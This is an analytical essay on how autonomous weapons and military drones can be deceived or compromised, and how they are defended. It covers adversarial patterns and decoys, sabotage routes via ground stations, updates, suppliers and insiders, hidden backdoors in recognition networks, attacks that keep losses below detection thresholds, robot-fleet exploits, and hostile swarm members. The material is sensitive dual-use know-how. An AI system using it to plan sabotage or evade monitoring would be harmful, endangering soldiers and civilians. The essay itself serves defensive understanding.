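
DARPA says that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that researchers usually test them under well-controlled conditions. Wilson and Donnelly write in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* that adversaries now use patches that can make a tank invisible to a drone's software, but the two authors did not test any patches themselves, and DARPA's account is more credible. However, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that nobody has a well-developed way to assess battlefield AI for such weaknesses. The lack of demonstrated attacks is therefore partly due to a lack of testing.

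The software differs too. The signs in CHAI work only on models that can read, and nothing about the Molniya's object-recognition code suggests that it can. Ukrainian last-stage modules follow whatever the pilot has drawn a box around, so a pattern that stops software from recognizing a tank may not stop them from following one. Wilson and Donnelly also report that Russia's KUB loitering munition may lock on to contrast in the image instead of using a neural network. If so, a pattern designed to exploit a neural network would have none to exploit, although smoke might still work.

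**Time near the target** is another difference. A drone that detects its target from a kilometre away and flies at 50 metres a second arrives in 20 seconds. The FlyTrap umbrellas worked well at up to 20 metres and might work at 40. This drone would cover 40 metres in 0.8 seconds, which leaves almost no time to steer it.

The short approach helps a target that is trying to hide. In 20 seconds, at 25 frames a second, the program examines 500 frames, and a pattern that hides the target in 95% of them leaves it detectable in 25. A munition that circles for half an hour examines 45,000 frames and would detect the target in 2,250. Whether a few detections are enough to trigger an attack depends on the weapon's design.

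**Several sensors** make deception harder, and Zhang and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons why hiding attacks threaten the US military less than academic research implies. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells its testers to consider effects on multiple sensors, since the test drone has a thermal camera as well as a colour one. But the benefit depends on how the software combines them. Suppose a pattern hides a truck from the colour camera 80% of the time and from the thermal camera 10% of the time, independently, and a dummy truck fools the two cameras equally often:

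| Rule for attacking | Pattern hides the real truck | Weapon accepts the dummy |
|---|---|---|
| Either camera detects a truck | 8% | 82% |
| Both cameras must detect a truck | 82% | 8% |

Making the weapon harder to hide from also makes it easier to fool with dummies, at least with rules this simple. More complex software can weigh the two cameras' readings against each other, but it can't remove the trade-off entirely. The RAND study assumed a surveillance system with cameras, radar and radio interception, and people who checked every detection. A cheap drone with one camera has neither the other sensors nor the human checks.

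**Adversarial training** means adding deceptive pictures with the correct labels to the training data, so that the program learns to recognize a tank with a pattern on it. Xie and colleagues know of no version made for trackers, because existing methods mainly aim to stop programs from mislabeling objects. Zhang and colleagues expect that once the owner has discovered a particular pattern, developing a software patch will take days to weeks and installing it will take hours. Discovering the pattern may take much longer. If a one-way drone has no radio, its owner gets no report of why it missed and may have to work out the reason from the enemy's photographs.

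In IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks recommended that armed forces use the simpler remedy of keeping a person involved in decisions, because these patterns do not fool people. He also explained that attacks are likely because armed forces want to use these machines in places where the enemy controls the surroundings. His remedy works for piloted drones but rules out autonomous weapons.

### Plain decoys

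Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary methods of hiding are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than adversarial ones. They did not test decoys, but much the same argument applies to them. A decoy's builder needs to know what the enemy wants to destroy and roughly what it looks like to the weapon's sensors, but does not need access to the software. A software update won't necessarily make the decoy useless, because a program changed to ignore everything shaped like a tank would also miss real tanks.

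Decoys can fool people as well as software, which is a great advantage for a defender who can't tell which approaching drones have pilots. An adversarial pattern might protect a truck from the autonomous drones but could make it more conspicuous to people.

Studying a captured module still helps a decoy builder, who can then leave out details that the software does not use. A dummy propane tank meant for a Molniya would have to stand within the area that the drone searches, yet far enough from the real tank for the explosion to do no harm, which may be impossible in a crowded city.

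Decoys also work better against a few weapons than against many. If a real launcher stands among four perfect copies and a single weapon attacks one of the five at random, the launcher survives 80% of the time. If five weapons choose independently, it survives 33% of the time (0.8^5). Against many weapons, the defender needs more decoys or must move the launcher between attacks.

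## Compromising the software before launch and across a fleet

Jamming, false signals and decoys act on a weapon that is already on its way. A target that gains access to the weapon's software before launch has more time and can achieve more. For example, it can alter a drone's mission file to make the drone attack its owner's fuel depot, which jamming cannot do. The drone would execute the altered file as it would any other. Tampering with the software before launch is also the only realistic way to take control of a weapon that has no radio.

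### Routes that avoid the battlefield

The most direct route is the **ground station**, the computer and radio that a crew uses to plan missions and send orders. Zeniewski notes in *UAVs at crossroads of modern warfare and cyber security* that military drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 have strong encryption, which most consumer drones lack. But even these military drones can be vulnerable if an attacker compromises their ground stations, supply chains or updates to their firmware, the software built into their hardware. Authentication doesn't stop an intruder who sends orders from the owner's computer, because that computer holds the secret key.

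Malicious **updates** can reach far more weapons. A weapon can check that new software comes from its maker, but the check fails if an intruder in the maker's network adds malicious code before the maker approves the release. Russian hackers did this to SolarWinds, whose customers installed the compromised software as a routine update.

Attackers have a third route through **suppliers**. Many military systems use civilian components that weren't designed to withstand military attackers, and Vignard warns that buyers then have to add the security themselves. An attacker who alters a component may not know where it will end up, since the same small computer might go into a drone or a warehouse robot. Israel solved this problem in Lebanon by becoming the supplier. Hezbollah bought thousands of pagers with explosives hidden inside, and Israel set them off in September 2024. A front company could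 sell altered flight computers in the same way, particularly to a buyer who depends on resale markets, as Russia does for the Molniya's Nvidia modules.

Maintenance equipment can carry malicious code to machines that never connect to a network. Stuxnet got into an isolated Iranian uranium plant on removable drives, then changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. A laptop that technicians plug into one munition after another could infect a whole depot.

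Insiders may not need an exploit. A technician who loads mission files can deliberately load the wrong one, and a programmer can plant a flaw that looks accidental.

| Route | Weapons within reach | Main difficulty for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ground station | Those that one unit launches | Staying hidden on a computer that soldiers use every day |
| Updates | Every weapon that installs the update | Getting into the maker's network and past its checks |
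| Suppliers | Every weapon with the altered part | Knowing where the part will go |
| Maintenance equipment | Every weapon that the equipment services | Getting the code to an isolated computer |
| Insiders | Those that the person can reach | Recruiting someone and keeping them from being caught |

Taking control of a weapon this way is harder than disabling it. If the weapon has no radio, the attacker can't send it new orders in flight, so the malicious code must already contain them. An attacker who planted the code two years before a war would have to guess which targets would matter. A simple rule that disables the weapon, such as one that stops the warhead from arming inside the attacker's borders, would stay useful for much longer. The owner would never test the weapon there, so ordinary trials would not reveal the rule. To turn the weapon on its owner, the attacker would probably need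 access to the ground station shortly before launch.

### Cases from the war in Ukraine

Hackers on both sides have attacked the organizations behind drones, but there is no confirmed case of anyone using these methods to seize a weapon in flight.

In July 2025, the Russian developers of "1001", a modified firmware that adapts Chinese DJI drones for military use, said that intruders had broken into the servers that distribute it. Operators saw false messages on their terminals. Such access could let an attacker send altered software to thousands of drones, but there is no public evidence that the intruders did so. They may have been unable to, or the developers may have noticed too soon. In February 2024, Ukrainian military intelligence claimed that it had disabled a program that Russian units used to adapt and control DJI drones.

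In the same month as the attack on 1001, Ukrainian military intelligence and two groups of volunteer hackers claimed to have destroyed 47 terabytes of data at Gaskar, a Russian drone maker. If the claim is true, the attack probably slowed production for a time, but it would not have affected drones that Russia already had. Stolen design files could be more useful to Ukraine than the disruption, because they would let it look for flaws in the drones' software without first recovering wreckage.

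Ukraine has also reportedly put malware in its own drones in case Russia captures them. In the spring of 2025, Russian soldiers described malware that damaged the USB port of a computer connected to the drone, and malware that stopped technicians from reprogramming the drone. Claims that malware could let Ukraine regain control of a reused drone or locate its new operator are harder to believe without an example. The malware makes studying wreckage slower and riskier, although technicians can protect themselves by using a cheap computer with no network connection.

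### What American testers have found

The best systematic evidence comes from the United States, which publishes some results of tests on its own weapons. Most of the systems tested are crewed aircraft, ships, radars and networks, so the evidence is about weapons in general.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, drew wide attention to the problem with *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). The report found that the Pentagon had been late to prioritize the security of its heavily computerized weapons. In one test, two people gained access to a weapon system within an hour and full control of it within a day. Clark's *Document* (2018) summarizes the most worrying result, which was that mission-critical flaws routinely turned up in systems that programme officials believed were secure. The Pentagon had concentrated on protecting office networks,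 according to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018), and GAO concluded that it probably had "an entire generation of systems" built without adequate attention to cybersecurity. Nobody had tested every system, so the known flaws were probably a small sample.

Vignard cites a 2014 review by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), which found that nearly all the weapon systems it examined were significantly vulnerable to cyber attack. As late as fiscal year 2023, the office reported that "relatively simple" cyber attacks delivered by radio had critically disrupted missions.

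The newest results are somewhat better. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated six of 12 systems survivable. Four were not survivable and two were partly survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30%) were survivable. But the new sample is small, and the systems differ from year to year. If each system still had a 30% chance of being rated survivable, there would be about a 12% chance of six or more of the 12 getting that rating.

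DOT&E also reports that the military's red teams, which imitate enemy hackers, are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Defences may have improved, but the reason may partly be that the red teams are falling behind real enemy hackers, since DOT&E says in the same passage that the teams need more resources. Commanders also remain cautious about letting the teams do anything during an exercise that might disrupt the training, and some tests put certain networks or subsystems off limits.

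Physical security is a weak point. In nine tests, DOT&E sent teams to try to enter secure military facilities in person, and at multiple sites they found weaknesses that gave them access to computer systems. This matters for autonomous weapons because even a munition that never connects to a network is stored in a building, along with the computers used to service it.

The testers know less about the earlier stages of supply and development. DOT&E recommends cyber assessments of the supply chains and of the "software factories", the shared tools and processes that developers use to build and release military code. A test of the finished weapon may miss malicious code that activates only on a particular date or in a particular place.

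GAO's latest *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, published in July 2026, suggests that programmes are checking their cyber security less than they should. It found that fewer major programmes carried out cyber assessments before key decisions than a year earlier. Of 19 programmes on a faster track, meant to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within five years, only four had completed, or planned to complete, the recommended assessments before moving on, compared with three of 12 a year earlier. Some programmes test later than recommended, but a flaw is harder to repair once the design is settled.

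Most programmes also have no strategy for "zero trust", the principle that a system should verify every attempt to connect, even from inside its own network. One reason programme officials gave GAO was that their weapon had no network connection. Stuxnet showed that malware can reach systems without one, so these weapons still need protection, though it may be reasonable to spend the money on securing maintenance equipment instead.

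Staff cuts make the trend harder to interpret. *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (Breaking Defense, June 2026) reported GAO's finding that cuts since May 2025 had limited how deeply and widely DOT&E could oversee weapons, including those on the faster track. Fewer testers will find fewer flaws even if the weapons are no more secure, so a better score in the next report would be weaker evidence that security had improved.

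Russia and China publish nothing comparable. The makers of cheap Ukrainian and Russian drones probably do much less testing than the Pentagon, since they bring out new models within weeks and expect to lose most of what they build.

### What autonomy adds

Autonomous weapons inherit all these problems, and Vignard argues that three of them become worse.

First, repairs may take longer to reach a weapon than a website. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protects internet connections, went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years. Vignard quotes an estimate that such flaws last ten months on average before somebody finds and repairs them. A website's operators can install the repair the same day, but a munition in a sealed container may have to wait for its next inspection. If technicians open the container once a year, the repair will wait another six months on average, so the flaw will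 be open for about 16 months. A weapon that patrols at sea for months without contact may also have to wait for repairs.

A faster update channel would shorten the delay, but it would also let an intruder reach every weapon faster. AI systems that find flaws make the delay more dangerous because they reduce the time an attacker needs.

The second problem is that an autonomous weapon has no operator to intervene. A pilot whose drone turns towards friendly troops can try to stop it or at least warn them. Vignard describes such a person as a redundant safety feature, which designers remove when a weapon becomes too fast or too opaque for anyone to intervene. An operator can also report what happened after the mission. The owner of a one-way drone with no radio gets no such report, and the explosion may destroy the malicious code.

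The third is that malicious behaviour can pass for normal behaviour, since the people who supervise these systems are used to surprises.

A modest attack could be hard to detect. Suppose an owner launches 100 autonomous drones a month and 20 normally miss, a number that varies by about four either way by chance. If an attacker's code makes five more miss each month, a monthly total of 25 would not look unusual. Over a year the owner would see 300 misses instead of 240, well outside the normal variation of about 14. But by then the enemy would also have moved its jammers, changed its decoys and bought new interceptors, and any of these could explain the difference.

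The attacker can keep this secrecy only by keeping the effect small. Making five more drones miss each month is useful but won't save a city, and making all 100 miss will alert the owner on the first day. This is Maschmeyer's trade-off again, and it suggests that an attacker with deep access would often do best to wait and use that access once.

Sabotage is especially hard to find in recognition software. A programmer who reads ordinary code may notice an instruction not to attack inside a certain border. But a neural network stores what it has learned as millions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them that the network will ignore trucks with a white stripe. Vignard wrote in 2017 that there was no way to verify that such a network would perform as requested. Comparing the file in the weapon with the approved original would reveal a substitution made after approval, but not tampering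 with the original itself.

### One flaw in a thousand weapons

Weapons of one class share software flaws, so the number that fail together matters to their owner as well as the average number that fail.

If each weapon in a fleet of 1,000 has its own independent 1% chance of having a flaw that the enemy can use, the owner would lose about ten weapons, with less than a 1 in 500 chance of losing more than 20. If all 1,000 run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that it contains such a flaw, the average loss is still ten, but the owner has a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all of them.

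The owner can spread the risk by dividing the fleet among several versions of the software. If each version has an independent 1% chance of a flaw, the results are:

| Versions of the software | Average loss | Chance of losing any weapons | Chance of losing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 10 | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.6% | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 10 | almost 100% | practically zero |

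Diversity replaces a rare disaster with small losses that happen more often, though it does not reduce the average loss. This is usually a good exchange for a country that relies on the weapons for its survival.

The calculation understates the risk of a uniform fleet in one respect. It treats the 1% as an accident that could happen at any time, but an enemy who finds the flaw can keep it secret until the day the owner needs the weapons most. An enemy will also search harder for flaws in a uniform fleet, because each exploit defeats more weapons. An exploit that costs $5 million works out at $5,000 per weapon if it defeats 1,000 of them and $50,000 if it defeats 100.

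In another respect, the table overstates the benefit of diversity, because versions are seldom fully independent. Two makers may write their own programs but buy the same computer, use the same open-source flight software and train on the same pictures. A flaw in any of these would affect both versions, and the chance of losing the whole fleet would be much closer to 1% than to 1 in 10,000.

Diversity also has disadvantages. Ten versions need ten sets of tests and repairs, and the weapons may not work well together. Vignard warns that algorithms from different suppliers can interact in unplanned ways, and gives an example from online bookselling. Two sellers' pricing programs, each working as designed, kept reacting to each other until a biology textbook that normally cost less than $40 was on sale for more than $23 million. A similar interaction between armed machines could end in friendly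 fire, and an enemy who understood both algorithms might start one deliberately.

Weapons can also share weaknesses outside their own software. DOT&E found that connections between systems and networks magnify the risk from local flaws. Forces that move several missions onto the same cloud computing services also concentrate risk there. In exercises, red teams used access to networks in one part of the world to prepare attacks in another. An owner could therefore buy ten different kinds of drone and still lose them all if an attacker compromises a planning system that sends mission files to every one.

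### Flaws that spread from machine to machine

An attacker who can reach only one machine in a fleet may still reach the others if the machines can infect each other. In 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre showed that this was possible in principle for commercial robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes the flaw they found in four models from the Chinese company Unitree, two four-legged and two humanoid.

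The robots accept a short-range Bluetooth connection during set-up. The secret keys that protected it were built into the software, and Makris had already published them, so anyone within range could gain complete control of a robot. An infected robot could then find and infect others nearby without human help. The researchers published only a demonstration that restarts a robot, but Makris said an attacker could also install hidden software and block later updates. Blocking updates is the more serious threat to an owner, because every machine would then have to be repaired by hand.

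If each infected machine takes one minute to infect another, the number of infected machines doubles every minute, growing from one to more than 1,000 in ten minutes. In practice, the infection would spread more slowly because machines would move out of range and some attempts would fail.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and went public in September, after the company had stopped replying. Unitree then said it had completed most of the fixes. Meanwhile, police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing one of the affected models, and Makris said they ignored his attempts to warn them. Small armed forces that buy commercial machines could easily end up in the same position.

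A year later, after about three months of work, Olivier Laflamme found another way to take over Unitree's G1 humanoid. Paganini (2026) reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* that the attack relied partly on the company's own online service, which helped unlock robots without checking that the person asking owned them. Unitree fixed that flaw within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. The flaws in the robots themselves will take longer to repair. Laflamme said an intruder could, among other things, replace the robot's AI models and switch off its collision detection.

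Laflamme tried the spreading attack on only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread. The robots are good evidence that a maker can sell thousands of machines with the same serious flaw, and that fixing one flaw may leave others. They are weaker evidence about military drones, because they are not weapons and the makers of military drones can leave out Bluetooth and use separate keys for each machine.

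Infection in flight also requires the weapons to accept data from each other. The six Molniyas that flew to Zaporizhzhia transmitted nothing, so malicious code could not have spread among them after launch. Shaheds that relay signals through a mesh network exchange data, but a drone can pass on a video stream without running a program that arrives with it. There is no public evidence that anyone has spread malicious code through such a network.

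### Hostile members of a swarm

In a true swarm, the weapons exchange messages to decide together what to attack, so an enemy who controls a few of them can try to mislead the others without infecting them.

The difficulty appears with only three drones. Suppose A orders B and C to attack, but C is hostile and tells B that A ordered a withdrawal. B cannot tell whether C sent a false report or A is hostile and sent different orders to B and C. A fourth drone, D, solves the problem. If D is honest, it confirms to B that A ordered an attack, and B can follow the majority.

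Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved the general rule in 1980. If the members cannot sign their messages, n machines can reach reliable agreement despite f hostile ones only if

- n ≥ 3f + 1

A swarm of ten machines can therefore tolerate three hostile members, since 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. Tolerating four would take 13 machines, and a swarm of 100 could tolerate 33.

Signed messages remove this limit. If A signs its order with a key that only A has, C can't change the order without B detecting it. The honest drones can then agree on A's order however many of the others are hostile, as long as messages between honest drones arrive on time, which a jammer could prevent. Each drone also needs its own key, because C could forge an order from A if they shared one.

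Agreement does not guarantee a good decision, either. Suppose seven honest drones look at a vehicle, and four classify it as a tank and three as a bus. If three hostile drones also vote "bus", the 4–3 majority for "tank" becomes a 6–4 majority for "bus". Every drone accepts the same result, as the rule requires, but the enemy has chosen it. Signatures do not prevent this, because the hostile drones are signing false reports of what their own cameras detected.

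These protections work only if the enemy controls no more than part of the swarm. If each of ten drones has an independent 1% chance of being hostile, the chance that four or more are hostile is about 1 in 500,000. If all ten run the same software and it has a 1% chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that all ten are hostile is 1 in 100, or 5,000 times higher. For voting to protect a swarm, its owner therefore needs to run different software on different drones, even though this makes it harder for them to work together.

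## How weapons are protected, and what the protection costs

Running different software on different drones limits how many an enemy can defeat by exploiting one flaw, but each drone still needs protection. *Hardening* a system means designing and maintaining it so that an attacker has fewer ways in. A designer has to harden the radio, navigation, sensors and software separately, because a technique that protects one usually does little for the others. The surest way to prevent attacks through the command link is to build the drone without one, but then its owner can't call off a strike.

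| Defence | Attack it stops | What it costs the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands | Forged and replayed orders | Creating, loading and guarding secret keys |
| Separated software | An intruder who spreads from one program to the rest | Redesign and some extra computing |
| Tamper resistance | Extraction of keys and code from a captured weapon | A more expensive computer that is harder to repair |
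| Direction-sensitive antennas | Jamming and spoofing from a few transmitters | A larger, more expensive receiver |
| Navigation by stored images | Interference with satellite signals | A camera and fresh preparation for each route |
| Safe behaviour after a failure | Faults and intrusions that would cause a wrongful strike | More abandoned missions, some of them provoked by the enemy |

### Keys, antennas and safe failure

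Authentication works only while the key stays secret, and one-way drones often come down intact on enemy territory. To make a captured weapon harder to read, a designer can encrypt its software and keep the key in a chip that erases it if somebody opens the case. But the weapon has to decrypt its own software to fly, so the key must be somewhere on board, and a laboratory with enough time and a dozen captured weapons may well find it. Giving each weapon its own key for orders limits what an enemy gains from capturing one, but it doesn't protect the recognition software, which is the same in all of them.

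Direction-sensitive antennas protect satellite navigation from jamming. An ordinary receiver picks up signals from every direction, but these antennas combine the signals from several elements in a way that blocks the jammer. Suppose two elements stand side by side, half a wavelength apart. A signal from a satellite directly overhead reaches both at the same moment, so adding the two doubles it. A jammer's signal from the side reaches the second element half a wave late, so the two cancel out. By adjusting the delays, the receiver can cancel signals from whichever direction the jammer is in. An antenna with n elements can block up to n − 1 directions, which is why Beskrestnov wants transmitters all around a drone.

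*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) describes two further defences against spoofing. Satellites could authenticate their signals, but a weapon's designer has to wait for the satellites' operator to provide authentication. A drone can check its satellite position against a camera as well as its inertial sensors, but the camera needs recognizable ground below.

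Some attacks will succeed despite a weapon's protections. Scharre argued in Defense One that testers can harden a system only against the risks they know about, so the greater challenge is to make it fail safely. He proposed "human circuit breakers", people who could halt an autonomous weapon that starts to go wrong, much as stock exchanges automatically halt trading after a sudden crash.

Nobody can halt a weapon that has no communications link, so its safe behaviour has to be automatic. For example, the fuse might arm only if two independent navigation systems both place the weapon inside its assigned area. If an attacker spoofed only the satellite position, the weapon would then fail to explode, whereas without this rule it might have exploded in a village outside the area. But the rule also makes the weapon easier to defeat, since the target only has to make the two systems disagree.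 An owner who cares more about hitting the target than about preventing stray explosions will probably leave the rule out.

### Navigating by pictures of the ground

In October 2026 Ukrainian officials reported that two newer Russian attack drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, could navigate without satellites. According to Beskrestnov, in NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*, the crew load pictures of the ground along the route before launch, and the drone compares them with its camera's view. Ordinary Google images are good enough for basic orientation. Russia had already used this method on smaller drones, including the Molniya.

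The system, Susanin, matches pictures only at checkpoints, according to *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). The drone flies between checkpoints on its inertial sensors and corrects its position when it recognizes the ground at one. If it finds no match, it continues to the next. Suppose the checkpoints are 20 km apart and the inertial error is 2 km for every 100 km. The drone then reaches each checkpoint about 400 metres off course and corrects the error. If fog hides three checkpoints in a row, it reaches the fourth 1.6 km off course, perhaps too far away for its camera to see the ground it has to match.

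Darkness, heavy rain and haze cause the same problem, and over water, snow, steppe or desert there is little to recognize. Floods, new buildings and cleared forests make the stored pictures outdated. *SASGeo* (2026) also lists changes of season, altitude and viewing angle, and proposes matching roads, rivers and coastlines, which last longer than colours and textures. Russian sources claim that Susanin is accurate to within a few metres, which would probably require clear weather and up-to-date pictures.

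A defender can't jam a camera by radio but can change the image it captures. *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026) reports Beskrestnov's warning that if Geran drones with these cameras attack in large numbers at night, Ukraine may have to turn off lights, starting with roads and highways. This would demand little of the armed forces but would be dangerous for drivers.

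Russia is also working on navigation by the Earth's magnetic field. Militarnyi's *Russia Equips Geran Drones With Magnetometers for Improved Navigation* (2026) reported in October that the drones already had magnetometers, but Stanovych said in December that Russia was still studying the method. Both may be right, because a magnetometer used as a compass gives only a direction. To find its position from the magnetic field, the drone also needs a map of how the field varies from place to place.

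Neither method protects a weapon from an intruder who swaps the stored pictures or alters the route before launch.

### What HACMS proved

The best-known attempt to protect a drone's software was DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS. In 2013 its hired attackers broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a pilotless version of a military scout helicopter. They could have crashed it or diverted it anywhere, according to the developers' account, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack it, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

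The programme relied on *formal methods*, which use mathematical proof to establish what a program can and cannot do. For example, a program might set aside 64 bytes of memory for a radio message and then receive one of 200 bytes. If it doesn't check the length, it writes the other 136 bytes over neighbouring memory, which an attacker can sometimes use to take control. Testers can try thousands of messages and still miss one that triggers this error, but a proof shows that the program never writes more than 64 bytes, whatever message arrives.

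The researchers began with a hobby quadcopter. They rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code using formal methods and divided the software on its mission computer into compartments. Previously, anyone who broke into one part had access to everything.

A small program called seL4 kept the compartments apart. It is a *microkernel*, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program may read, change or send. Its 10,000 lines of code come with computer-checked proofs of several properties, including these:

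- the code does only what its specification allows
- if a program has no permission to change some data, nothing it does will change them
- no program can ever gain more permissions than the designer's policy allows

The helicopter's camera software ran in a compartment separate from the software that handled keys and orders. An intruder in the camera software therefore could not read the keys or send orders to the flight computer.

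DARPA gave the attackers six weeks to break into the modified helicopter, and they failed. It then gave them all the code and documentation and let them start inside the camera's compartment with full administrator rights, but they could not break out of that compartment. In February 2017 they tried again during a flight in Arizona with people on board. One attack came from the camera software and another from an infected USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attackers compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course safely. DARPA says that the test pilots noticed no loss of performance, and that nobody has hacked the system since, including at a public challenge at the DEF CON hackers' conference.

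### What the proofs left out

DARPA describes the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment, but the developers claim less. They proved properties of the microkernel and of the way their tools set up the compartments, although one of those proofs covers a precise model of the start-up program, not its code. They argued only informally that the whole helicopter was therefore secure. Much of the remaining software had weaker guarantees. For example, the team wrote the communications software in a language that prevents certain crashes but doesn't ensure that a program works correctly.

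The developers also excluded jamming and attempts to overwhelm the radio link with traffic. They assumed the cryptography was strong, and their proofs don't cover secrets that leak through how long a computation takes. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a class of attack that threatens both the HACMS approach and, when used alone, *runtime monitoring*, in which a program checks a drone's behaviour during flight.

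Another gap matters more for autonomous weapons. Attackers in control of the camera's compartment could still send false data to the mission software, which had to check the data before using them. This is tolerable on a scout helicopter, but in an autonomous weapon the camera and recognition software choose what to attack. Separation can keep a compromised recognition program from stealing keys or rewriting the flight software, but not from classifying a bus as a tank.

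HACMS did help owners keep the ability to recall a vehicle. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, lists a proof that the vehicle would act on any authenticated message it received. An intruder in the camera software therefore could not make a helicopter with this protection ignore its owner's order to stop. The proof also means that the helicopter would obey a thief who had the owner's key.

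### Formal methods since 2025

In June 2025 the US Air Force agreed to try the tools on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) gives the project about 24 months, so it should finish around the middle of 2027. One aim is to speed up testing, which can take 12 to 18 months for a typical software upgrade to an older weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* describes the Reaper project as the first of four demonstrations. The others involve the Army, the Navy, and NASA with the Space Force. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* also describes plans for smaller 18-month projects, in which attackers test a system before and after its developers apply the tools. These should give better evidence than HACMS of how much the tools improve an ordinary weapon.

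In the work closest to autonomous weapons, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran software for a team of surveillance drones inside a compartment controlled by seL4. The drones completed their mission in a simulation that included real hardware. Collins didn't change the autonomy software, which makes the method easy to adopt but also means nobody proved anything about the drones' decisions.

The work that proofs require has been the main obstacle to their wider use. BAE Systems' *DARPA Awards FAST Labs $6m PROVERS Contract* (2024) says that proofs are slow and difficult to produce, and that engineers have to rewrite them whenever the code or its specification changes. A manufacturer that releases a new drone every few weeks could hardly use proofs that take this much work.

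AI is quickly reducing this cost. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to prove part of a compiler correct without writing any proof code themselves. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported in March that existing language models had failed on a typical theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of correction, but models have improved a lot since. The harder problem may soon be deciding what to prove. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a proof as "only as trustworthy as the specification it establishes". A designer can specify that a program never writes outside its memory, but nobody has an equally exact specification of what a tank looks like to a camera through smoke.

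### Why nuclear missiles have no recall link

Owners of nuclear missiles have had to consider for decades whether they should be able to recall a missile after launch. Missiles on test flights usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile strays. The United States has never fitted such a device to missiles armed for war.

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), the physicist Sherman Frankel proposed a way to destroy missiles launched without authorization. Sensors would report every launch to a control centre, which would send a destruct code to the missile by satellite if nobody had authorized the launch. The code would be a random number that matched a copy inside the missile. With a 32-bit code and a limit of 100 attempts, an enemy's chance of guessing correctly would be about 1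 in 43 million.

Theft of the destruct codes is a greater danger than guessing. Frankel proposed changing the codes regularly and storing them in groups at separate sites, so that a spy could steal only a few. He also proposed a "disable code" that would permanently switch off a missile's destruct device. In a deliberate nuclear war, the owner would send the disable code, making any stolen destruct codes useless.

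The American military had rejected the idea long before. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, quote General Thomas Power, an early head of the Strategic Air Command, who warned that a recall device would let knowledgeable insiders "dud" the weapon. The quotation comes from a book by the journalist Eric Schlosser, who adds that the command feared the Soviet Union might find a way to blow up all the missiles in flight. That fear was plausible. Futter (2016), in *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, reports that American officials were considering cyber attacks on enemy missiles and their command systems.

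Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they were extremely uncomfortable with the device, mainly because it would make their weapons more complex and less reliable. They disliked it less than a lock that would stop them from launching without a code.

The disable code is Frankel's best answer to the fear that the destruct code could be stolen, but it would not protect missiles launched on warning of an attack. He would not send it to those missiles, because the government might discover within the next 20 minutes that the warning was false, and destroying them could then prevent a nuclear war. Their destruct devices would have to stay on, so a stolen destruct code would still work against them. Frankel also conceded that a president who could abort missiles might launch them as a bluff, though he thought this unrealistic.

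People keep proposing the idea. Former senator Sam Nunn promoted it as a cheaper protection against unauthorized launches than missile defence, according to Cole's *Strategic Weapons* (2001). Allen, a retired general, and Levin, a technology executive, argue that a secure one-way link is now possible if codes are loaded immediately before launch. They want the United States to include one in its next land-based missile, but acknowledge that the link's security depends on nobody having tampered with the missile's electronics.

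Better cryptography makes Frankel's case stronger than it was in 1990, but it can't settle the dispute. One successful theft could disable much of a country's nuclear force, and one mistaken launch could start a war, but nobody has a good estimate of how likely either is. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk", but a missile carries some risk with or without a recall link.

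For now the United States relies on safeguards that act before launch. The Arms Control Association describes Air Force rules that make it far easier for the software to prevent a launch than to permit one. These safeguards suit an autonomous weapon less well than a missile in a silo, which flies to a fixed target. The facts that should stop an autonomous weapon's attack, such as a bus pulling up beside the target, often appear only after launch.

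### The same choice for a loitering munition

A recall link is easier to justify on a loitering munition than on a nuclear missile. Losing a few hundred munitions to a stolen code would be a serious setback, but it would not leave a country without its nuclear deterrent. The recall device can also be simpler. Frankel thought that disarming a nuclear warhead in flight was not enough, because the threatened country would not hold back its own missiles unless it could see that the incoming one was gone. The owner of a loitering munition only needs to disarm it and let it fall.

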